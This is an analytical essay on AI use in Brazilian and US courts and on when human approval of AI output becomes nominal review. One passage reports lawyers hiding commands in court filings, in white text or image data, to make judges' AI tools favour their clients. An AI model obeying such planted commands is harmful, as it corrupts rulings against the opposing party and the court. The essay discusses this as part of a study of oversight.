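Fees, caps and page limits reduce what a court has to read, while courts that adopt AI usually hope to get through more cases with the people they already have. If Premise 6 is right, the relief won't last, because faster courts attract more lawsuits and using AI to read submissions encourages people to write them with AI. Brazil is a good place to test this because its judges and lawyers already use AI heavily.

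### How a shorter queue attracts claims

A lawsuit is worth more to the plaintiff if it ends sooner. For example, a worker might expect to win 6,000 reais on average, with each year of waiting making the money worth 10% less to her. Suing costs her 5,000 reais in fees and effort. With a two-year wait, the claim is worth 4,860 reais to her today, so she doesn't sue. With a one-year wait, it is worth 5,400, so she does. If a chatbot cuts her costs to 3,000, she sues even with the two-year wait. The chatbot saves her 2,000 reais, while the faster court adds only 540 to the value of her claim.

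The new cases then lengthen the queue again, which puts off the next plaintiff. Imagine a court that decides 1,000 cases a month, with a wait of 20 months. Each month cut from the wait brings in 20 more cases a month, and each month added keeps 20 away. AI lets the court decide 200 more cases a month, while chatbots bring in 300 more at any given wait. The queue settles when new cases equal decisions, at a wait in months of:

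wait = 20 + (extra cases − extra capacity) / 20

| Who uses AI | Cases filed and decided per month | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 20 months |
| Only the court | 1,200 | 10 months |
| Only plaintiffs | 1,000 | 35 months |
| Both | 1,200 | 25 months |

When only the court uses AI, new cases eventually fill all the extra capacity, but the wait halves and 200 more people a month get a decision. Filings then level off because the remaining queue discourages more of them. A shorter wait can't keep increasing filings indefinitely unless something else, such as ever cheaper drafting, keeps bringing in cases. When both the court and plaintiffs use AI, the court decides 20% more cases, but plaintiffs wait longer than they did at the start.

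Faster courts can also prevent lawsuits. A debtor who refuses to pay because a judgment would take two years gains much less by refusing if it would take two months.

### Telling feedback from coincidence

Filings and decisions both rise by 20% whether only the court uses AI or lawyers use it too. National totals that rise together therefore can't show whether faster courts attracted more cases or lawyers and judges adopted AI at about the same time.

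Better evidence would come from courts that received AI tools at different dates, ideally in random order. If speed attracts cases, filings should rise most in the courts that got the tools first. The rise should come after waits there have fallen, and mainly in the kinds of case that got faster. If litigants and courts adopted AI independently of each other, filings should rise just as much in courts without the tools. The count would have to exclude cases that plaintiffs moved from a slower court to a faster one.

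Brazilian courts should have some of the necessary records, because their internal systems must log when judges draft with generative AI, even if the judges choose not to tell the parties (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*). Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use, so outsiders see very little of it (Motta, 2026, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*). The logs also have gaps. An assistant to a judge in Minas Gerais said the office still used ChatGPT without reporting it, although the state court has its own tool that records every use (Galf, 2026, *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*).

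### Brazil's courts and their AI tools

Rest of World (2025), a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported that Brazil's courts had more than 140 AI systems and that judges were closing 75% more cases than in 2020. Lawyers, who also use AI, had filed over 39 million new suits in a year, and an official called the result a "vicious circle".

Brazil's courts are overloaded. *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025), the yearly statistical report of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees nearly all of the country's courts, shows 18.6 new cases per 100 inhabitants in 2024. That is about four times the European average, and Brazil has half as many judges per head as Europe. Brazilian courts closed 2,389 cases per judge that year, compared with 252 in Europe. Many of the Brazilian cases must be very simple for judges to close so many, which also makes those cases suitable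 for software.

The figure of 140 seems to come from a 2023 study that counted 140 AI and automation projects across 62 courts. AI has since spread, and by July 2026, 94% of judicial bodies were using it, compared with 27% of city governments (Camargo, 2026, *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*).

The tools do quite different jobs. STF e CNJ's *Prestação de Contas da Gestão* (2025), a joint report by the Supreme Court and the CNJ, describes several at the Supreme Court:

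- MarIA, the court's first generative tool, drafts the standard summary at the head of a judgment and the account of the case in appeals. It also makes a first analysis of complaints that a lower court has defied a Supreme Court ruling.
- Victor spots appeals on questions that the court has already taken up as a general issue, so that staff can send them back to the lower court.
- VitórIA groups cases by subject, which helps the court find questions that it could settle once for thousands of people.

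Victor and VitórIA can save far more work than a drafting tool, because one ruling may resolve a whole group of cases. They also give future plaintiffs less reason to sue over a question the court has settled.

Lower-court judges often use commercial chatbots. Roberto Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, told Galf that the volume of cases in his civil court is "absurd" and that he moved there only because he was willing to work with AI. In repetitive cases he sometimes enters just a general prompt containing his usual legal views, and he and his staff check the result against the file. His colleague Guilherme Madeira Dezem decides before asking AI for a draft. Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge with fewer but more complex cases, encourages her staff to avoid AI. The volume of cases clearly influences how much these judges delegate, though whether they still make the decisions themselves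 is a separate question.

### Where the closed cases came from

The official totals for the last two years look like a success for AI. The 2025 figures come from Souza and Cockell (2026), in *Correio Jurídico*. The number of cases closed that year is calculated from their statement that courts closed 110.4 cases for every 100 new ones.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 39.4 million | 40.9 million |
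| Closed cases | 44.8 million | about 45.2 million |
| Pending at year's end | 80.6 million | 75.5 million |

The CNJ puts the fall in pending cases during 2025 at 3.4 million, so it has evidently revised the 2024 total down a little.

Much of the fall has nothing to do with AI. Brazilian governments used to sue over huge numbers of small tax debts and then leave the cases idle for years. After a Supreme Court ruling, the CNJ told judges to end suits for up to 10,000 reais with no useful activity for a year, if nobody had served the debtor or seized any property. Governments must now also register a debt publicly before they sue over it. Courts ended about 13 million tax suits between October 2023 and July 2025, and new suits fell by 37% in 2024.

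Closing 13 million suits in 22 months works out to 7.1 million a year at an even pace. Without those closures, courts would have closed about 37.7 million cases in 2024, fewer than the 39.4 million that came in. This estimate somewhat overstates the effect, because judges would have closed some of those suits anyway. In 2025 pending tax suits fell by 4.4 million, a million more than the total backlog did, so the backlog of other cases grew by a million. It would have grown by about 1.5 million if a federal court had not ended some 500,000 cases about workers' savings accounts after another Supreme Court ruling.

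The comparison with 2020 exaggerates the judges' gains too, because the pandemic disrupted courts and kept people from suing. If 44.8 million is 75% more than in 2020, judges closed only about 25.6 million cases that year. Labour suits show how misleading a low starting point can be. Based on figures in Correio Braziliense (2026), they rose from about 1.78 million in 2021 to 2.47 million in 2025, but were still about 19% below their 2016 record. The newspaper attributes the growth to economic recovery and to workers and employers adjusting to a labour reform.

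The official total of 39 million new suits also counts some disputes more than once, for instance when a case returns for enforcement or goes to appeal. Only 24.7 million of the 40.9 million new cases in 2025 were original actions. When judges decide more quickly, more judgments are ready for appeal or enforcement, so the number of "new" cases can rise without any additional disputes. A rise in the official total may therefore reflect this effect rather than faster decisions attracting new disputes.

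Growth also started long before chatbots. Campos (2026), in *Data Venia*, reports that new cases rose by 61% between 2009 and 2025, while the number of judges rose by 18%. New cases grew by about 3% a year on average over that period, and by 3.5% in 2025. Growth in 2024 looks more unusual, at about 11% excluding tax suits. That increase is compatible with lawyers' growing use of AI, but also with the recovery in labour suits.

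Some lawyers do file lawsuits in very large numbers. Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts* describes services that turn a passenger's ticket data into a claim against the airline within minutes, and airlines that automate their responses. Becker and Nogueira's *IA amplia litigância predatória e desafia Judiciário* (2026) argues that AI has increased serial lawsuits and led courts to build ways of detecting abuse. The CNJ is developing one such system, Atalaia. In these examples, the volume of filings leads courts to adopt AI. Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) also attributes the courts' adoption of AI to their overload. None of these sources shows that faster courts then attracted more lawsuits, which would have to happen for the circle the official described to exist.

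Waits have hardly fallen enough to have much effect on the number of cases filed. Cases closed in 2024 had taken two and a half years on average, and those closed in 2025 had taken two months less. Under the earlier example's assumptions, getting a decision two months sooner is worth less than 100 reais to the worker with the 6,000-real claim.

### The MIDAS experiment in Fortaleza

The state court of Ceará, in Brazil, developed a tool called MIDAS for its clerks and tested how much time it saves (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026, *AI and Judicial Productivity*). After each ruling, a clerk has to prepare a document that puts it into effect, such as a summons or a notice to the parties. MIDAS groups rulings with similar wording. If ten rulings each order a summons in a debt case, the clerk works out the procedure once and then fills in the ten names and addresses. The tool doesn't write rulings,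 and a mistake in grouping wastes time but doesn't change anyone's case.

The pilot ran from 30 June to 14 August 2025 with 62 clerks in Fortaleza. Of the 37 in the treatment group, 15 worked only with MIDAS and 22 used it for part of their work. The other 25, the control group, handled rulings one by one. A program randomly selected some rulings from each MIDAS group and sent them to the control clerks. The clerks were not randomly assigned to treatment or control.

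Clerks with MIDAS produced about 10 more documents a day than the control group, an increase of 37%. The estimate stayed between 8 and 10.5 when the researchers adjusted for the type of ruling or left out exceptionally productive days and clerks. They assumed that control clerks produced 30 documents a day and calculated that MIDAS cut the time per document from 16 minutes to 12. However, the 37% increase implies that control clerks averaged closer to 26 a day, which would mean a cut from about 18 minutes to 13.

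The result is less secure than one would expect from a randomised trial. The main estimate is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). Urgent rulings couldn't wait for MIDAS to group them, so they made up 44% of the control group's work and 2% of the treatment group's. The researchers adjusted for this, but they couldn't fully adjust for the possibility that the faster clerks happened to get the tool, because their statistical model assumes that differences between clerks are unrelated to which group they were in. Comparing each clerk's output before and during the pilot would have been a stronger test. Pierri and colleagues call the estimate a lower bound because many clerks used MIDAS only part of the time, but that holds only if the two groups were equally able at the start.

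Plaintiffs deciding whether to sue would notice only how long a ruling waits for its document, so that wait matters more to them than the clerk's speed. Among non-urgent rulings, the median wait was six days with MIDAS and two days without it. The pilot wasn't designed to measure delay, and even the non-urgent rulings differed in type between the two groups, so MIDAS may not have caused the longer wait. But grouping works better when rulings have piled up, so a clerk can become faster while each ruling waits longer.

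Speeding up clerks may also just shift the delay to judges. If ten clerks each go from 26 documents a day to 36, together they could handle 360 rulings a day instead of 260. But if the judges issue only 300, output rises by 15% and the clerks run out of work. The study didn't measure the effect on the backlog or on the quality of the documents. Ceará now plans a statewide randomised trial that adds a drafting tool for judges. If the court assigns whole districts at random and also counts new lawsuits in each, the trial could test premise 6 directly.

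### Judges in the United States

US federal judges use AI much less routinely. Of 502 judges sent a survey, 112 replied. Over 60% of those had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22.4%, about 25 judges, did so weekly or daily. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The share of all 502 who had used AI could range from about 14%, if none of the judges who didn't reply had used it, to over 90%, if all of them had.

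The number of cases brought by people without lawyers grew rapidly in the same courts, even though these cases take about as long as before, so shorter waits can't explain the growth. Plaintiffs seem to have started using AI for reasons other than faster decisions.

AI has also introduced errors into court orders, and correcting them takes up some of the time it saves. In 2025, federal judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi withdrew orders containing mistakes such as invented quotations and people who weren't parties to the case. Both later told Senator Charles Grassley that a staff member had used AI and that the draft had gone out without the usual review. In Brazil, a judge's assistant told Galf about a judgment that named witnesses who had never been part of the case. The court corrected it after one of the parties objected. If AI saves half an hour on each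 of 100 rulings but correcting one of them takes 20 hours, the court loses 40% of the time saved.

### Two parties and one judge

Premise 6 can hold even if the speed of the court makes no difference, because the parties to a lawsuit compete with each other. Suppose two of them are fighting over 100. If both file short briefs, the judge splits it equally. If only one uses AI to file a much longer brief, the split shifts to 60–40 in that party's favour. Using AI costs 2. The table gives A's result first:

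| | B files a short brief | B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| A files a short brief | 50, 50 | 40, 58 |
| A uses AI | 58, 40 | 48, 48 |

Whatever B does, A gains 8 by using AI, and the same is true for B. Both therefore use it and end up with 48 each. Both would prefer to return to short briefs, but either would gain by breaking an agreement to do so. If a short brief has 10 pages and a long one 100, the court has 200 pages to read instead of 20 and reaches the same equal split.

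A page limit can remove the incentive if it is tight enough. If each additional page shifts the split by the same amount, 90 additional pages are worth 10, so a party needs 18 to recover the cost of 2. With a limit of 25 pages, AI could add only 15, so neither party would use it. But if the cost falls to 0.5, five additional pages are worthwhile, and the limit would have to drop to 14. The parties might still use AI to write better short briefs, which would not harm the court.

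A judge who ignores length removes the incentive to write long briefs without imposing a length limit, provided the parties believe that length won't matter. If they think length has a chance *q* of swaying the judge, a long brief gains 10*q* on average, so it is worth its cost whenever *q* is above 20%. A lawyer may also keep writing because the other side has to answer. If the judge treats unanswered arguments as conceded, a brief with 50 weak arguments can win something from an opponent who has time to answer only 40. To remove this incentive, the judge would need to ignore weak arguments even when they go unanswered.

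The equal split at the start is a generous assumption. If B is a company whose lawyers have always filed long briefs, A may have been getting 40 before using AI and 48 after. The longer brief makes the outcome fairer to A, but the court still has more to read. A page limit on both sides would give A 50 without adding to the court's reading.

AI on the judge's side could weaken this competition or intensify it. Software that summarises every brief in one page makes length less impressive, but software that lists each side's arguments may reward the party with more of them. Galf reports that some Brazilian lawyers hid commands in court documents, in white text or in the data attached to images, to make judges' AI tools favour their clients, and that the CNJ approved a protocol against this in June 2026. These commands would be pointless if only people read the files, so the courts' use of AI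 clearly changed what these lawyers submitted. The commands are better evidence for premise 6 than any of Brazil's filing totals, although they add almost nothing to the length of a document.

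## When human approval is no longer review

A judge's signature on an AI-drafted ruling does not show whether the judge worked through the whole file or glanced at the first page. Review is nominal if the person who approves had no real chance to catch an error. AI can also assist people by helping them find, understand or write something that they still judge for themselves. Whether a tool leads to nominal review or assistance depends on how much time people have, what else they see and what happens when they disagree with it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, cites repeated warnings that review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the AI's text is fluent enough.

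### The Secretary of Agriculture and his staff

Officials relied on other people to read for them long before AI. In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a "full hearing" first. The agents sued, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence and knew about it only from talking to employees. An acting secretary had heard the oral arguments but didn't make the decision.

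In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a hearing was not full if the Secretary of Agriculture decided the matter without considering the evidence: "The one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary then had to consider the evidence that justified his decision. The Court was interpreting one statute, for a procedure that resembled a trial, so the ruling doesn't settle how much an official must read of 30,000 comments on a proposed rule.

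The agents won again in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), when the U.S. Supreme Court voided the order for lack of a full hearing. But when the dispute came back in 1941, the Court said the trial court should not have let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary about how he had studied the record, just as they could not question a judge that way. So the official has a duty to consider the evidence, but the people affected can rarely find out whether he did.

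### When the subordinate is an AI system

In *Ticking the Boxes*, Tara Aida points out that a manager can tell an employee to rebut every critical comment on a rule, but the employee may develop qualms while writing. Chatbots sometimes object too, so Aida's view that an AI system would just comply is a little too strong, but an office can reword its instructions until the objections stop. Writing a reply can also change the writer's mind, which is less likely to happen to an official who only edits a finished draft.

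Errors also spread differently. If one of ten clerks can't make sense of handwritten payslips, a tenth of the files that contain them are affected, whereas the same weakness in the office's only AI model affects all of them. However, the office can test the model on a thousand old files and count its mistakes before relying on it, and few clerks would accept such a test.

Neither difference makes it wrong to let AI sift evidence. Under the reasoning in *Morgan*, the official must still appraise the evidence afterwards, which takes time.

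### Thirty minutes or three

Ten reviewers who each work 1,500 hours a year have 15,000 hours between them. With 30,000 submissions, they can spend 30 minutes on each. With 300,000, they have three minutes, enough to read about 750 words but not to check them, though the office would still record ten times as many completed reviews. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that once decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them, people keep approving them as a formality, based on superficial signs instead of understanding.

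Less time seems to make review worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which a creditor can get when the defendant doesn't respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff lawyers spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, the court should not have granted judgment at all, for example because the debt was too old to sue over. In 10%, it should have awarded the creditor less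 money.

These reviews were close to nominal even without AI. The law students who did the audit took 14 minutes per file. At that pace, 30,000 files would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000, so the court would need three or four more full-time reviewers, which is a feasible number.

### Whether people catch the system's mistakes

People may defer to a machine even when they have enough time. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared 41 policies with research on how people use automated advice. He found that people defer to the advice too readily and often overrule it in the wrong cases. Police in London, for instance, accepted a facial recognition system's matches three times as often as the matches were correct. US judges frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more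 detention.

Risk scores and face matches give a reviewer little to check, whereas a tool that reads documents can show the passage it relied on. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for default judgments that marks whether a file meets each legal requirement and highlights the evidence. They trained 66 law students, randomly gave some the assistant, and allowed everyone up to ten minutes per file. Students with the assistant judged 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and spent 26% less time on each. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some that students without it would have avoided.

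The benefit is less certain for the most serious defects because there were so few. Students with the assistant caught 9 of 11 defects that should have stopped a judgment, and those without it caught 8. When creditors asked for too much money, students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 cases, compared with 11 for those without it. The students also had a checklist and more than twice as much time as court staff. The experiment therefore shows that assistance can work under good conditions, but an office may not maintain those conditions if it uses the tool to get through more files.

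Another experiment suggests that AI help can fail where human correction is most needed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 general test items on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on items the model got right, but made no significant difference on items it got wrong.

Disagreeing with a machine can also be more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting them took extra effort. An office's own rules can add to that effort. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a participant from a civil-society organisation worried that caseworkers who are short of time may prefer to agree with Avola, a system that recommends decisions to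 them, because disagreeing may mean writing a report for quality-assurance staff.

### Code review when output doubled

The most detailed record of reviewers under growing volume comes from software development, where a programmer proposes a change to the code and a colleague reviews it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, each active developer was proposing about twice as many changes, and the company's total had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

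| Share of proposed changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Since total volume tripled, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

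A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it and found nothing wrong. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the thinner review doesn't seem to have let through many obvious faults. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses faults that don't lead to a reversal. A flat reversal rate is even weaker reassurance for a benefits office, because a person wrongly refused a benefit may go without, whereas a program failure often reveals faulty code.

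*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of programmers, found no sign that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up. Its interviews suggest that people turn to AI because the volume has grown, so AI users may already have had more to review.

### Four tests for an outsider

Courts rarely let anyone question officials about how they reached a decision, so testing whether their review is only nominal requires an auditor, an ombudsman or a researcher with access to the office's records.

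How often people overrule the system is the easiest thing to count, but the count means little without an independent estimate of the system's errors. Overruling it twice in 1,000 cases may be exactly right if it was wrong only twice, but if it was wrong 50 times, at least 48 errors got through. A high count isn't reassuring by itself either, as the American judges who overrode release recommendations show. In Los Angeles, the court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, and this looked like a problem only after researchers audited the sample and found six requests that it should have rejected.

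An auditor can also plant errors, as Naito recommends. For example, the auditor adds a false statement to some AI summaries and removes a true one from others, sees which changes officials notice, and corrects the rest before any decision goes out. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the planted ones shouldn't be too common. If one file in ten has a planted error, staff will seem more alert than they are when real errors occur in one file in 200. Planting 50 errors at that lower rate takes 10,000 files.

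If a system chooses which submissions people read, someone should read a random sample of the rest. Suppose it selects 10,000 out of 300,000, and an auditor reads 300 of the others without finding anything important. Then probably fewer than 1% of the unselected submissions are important, though that could still be as many as 2,900. At 30 minutes per submission, the audit takes 150 hours, or 1% of the ten reviewers' combined working hours for the year.

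Finally, the auditor can take away the AI summary and ask the reviewer to explain the submission's argument and why the submission failed. A reviewer who read it that morning should be able to answer in a few sentences. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who oversee AI research.

### An examiner, an official and a judge

In a hypothetical case, a patent examiner reads only the ten documents that a search tool ranks highest. She dismisses seven as irrelevant and compares the other three with the claims. She often overrules the tool, can explain her reasons and would probably notice a planted error in its description of a document. But when she grants the patent, she also accepts that no closer document exists, and for that she relies entirely on the tool. She has therefore reviewed the documents with AI assistance but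 approved the search without reviewing it. The problem would show up only if someone checked a sample of the documents that the tool ranked low, and she could partly fix it by running her own search.

An official who reads only summaries may notice that one contradicts itself, but not what it leaves out. An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the summary said something completely different. She caught the mistake by reading the summary, but an official who knew nothing else about the case might not have. Submitters may also start writing for the AI that summarises their submissions.

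Summaries may not even save much work. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting in legal complaints cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Software that sorts comments and directs officials to the relevant passages therefore looks like a better choice than software that replaces the comments with summaries.

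If a judge decides a case before asking AI for a draft, as Guilherme Madeira Dezem does in Brazil, the draft can't determine the outcome, though it may supply reasons the judge never had. A judge who reads the draft first might change half the words and keep the result, so the number of edits is a poor measure of the draft's influence. A better test would give two groups of judges the same closed case, one with an AI draft that rules for the claimant and the other with a draft that rules against. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second rule for the claimant, the draft changed the outcome for about 30% of the judges. Drafts by human clerks probably influence judges too, so the experiment should include some for comparison.

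### Legal limits on automated decisions

Twenty of the policies that Green surveyed restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. With several exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2021, Canada's rules for federal agencies required a person to make the final decision where the likely impact was high. Brazil's law allowed fully automated decisions but protected the people subject to them.

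Read literally, the word "solely" lets an office avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". The UK's data protection regulator has said that rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement, and a Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that use facial recognition. But none of the policies defined "meaningful" precisely. They suggested that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green doubts that this would help much, because people who are free to disagree with the system often do so in the wrong cases.

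A legal requirement for human approval can lead to review in name only. If a person must approve each of 300,000 decisions and the budget pays for ten people, each decision gets three minutes. The official who approved a decision may then take the blame for a faulty system that the agency chose and a company sold.

Green proposes that before adopting a tool, agencies show that it suits the decision and that people can actually oversee it. The agency would publish its evidence, and the public or its representatives would have to approve the tool. Agencies could gather much of that evidence by planting errors and checking random samples. The process would be slow for an office with a growing backlog, but a trial like the one with the 66 law students takes only an afternoon once the tool and test files exist.

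### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about the loss of human involvement on a much larger scale. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work, governments have less reason to care what people want. Problems in one system then spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to shape the law, until people can no longer influence their future at all. The closest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens.

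On this account, public consultations may continue but matter less, and decisions made by AI may become too complex for people to review without more AI. Suppose a benefits office tightens a rule, and 200 caseworkers see disabled people losing their payments. Some will use their discretion, complain to a manager or call a journalist. If software handles the files instead, perhaps nobody will see the pattern unless they look for it, though the software could find it in seconds.

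Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. The software company is a mild example of what a bad measure can hide. Its target was based on the number of completed changes, which reflected the extra output but not the less thorough review. A tribunal that measured its performance by cases closed would also miss a decline in how carefully it reviewed them.

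The argument is still mostly a prediction. Much of its case about states concerns taxes and armies, which don't change when a planning office buys a tool for summarising letters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up so far, but capable AI doesn't by itself make an office unresponsive. Showing that it does would require evidence that offices which delegate more to AI change their decisions less often when people object.

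### Appeals, elections and unread files

People can still appeal, sue or vote. Appeals are useful because they direct human time to the disputed cases. If people appeal 5% of 300,000 decisions and each appeal takes 30 minutes to review, that is 7,500 hours of work, compared with 150,000 for reviewing every decision at that depth. But somebody has to notice the mistake and have the means to challenge it. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond to the lawsuit, so most wrong judgments there probably stand. Suing the agency has the same weakness. Voters can punish a government for a scandal, but they have too many other concerns to correct a court that misses a defect in one case out of 25.

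A better reply is that AI may give neglected submissions a fuller reading than overworked staff can. Unaided human judgment is also flawed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites asylum and immigration studies that found extreme differences between judges even though courts had assigned the cases at random. Nobody can read 55 pages properly in four minutes. Software can go through all of them and point to the date that makes a debt too old, and this may be the only thorough reading the file gets.

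Naito objects that the total number of harmful mistakes matters more than the error rate. If applications triple while the error rate halves, harmful approvals rise by 50%. This is a good argument about dangerous drugs, where each wrong approval adds harm. It is weaker for benefit claims that would otherwise wait for months, because the delay also does harm.

Whether people get the fuller reading depends on how the office uses the time it saves. If the assistant shortened the four-minute reviews in Los Angeles by a quarter, the court would save about 500 hours a year, enough to spend 14 minutes on each of about 2,000 files. At the audit's rate of 4%, about 1,200 of the 30,000 files have a defect that should prevent judgment, so staff could examine nearly all of those if the assistant flagged the right ones. If the court cut its staff by a quarter instead, the remaining staff would have no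 time for these longer reviews.
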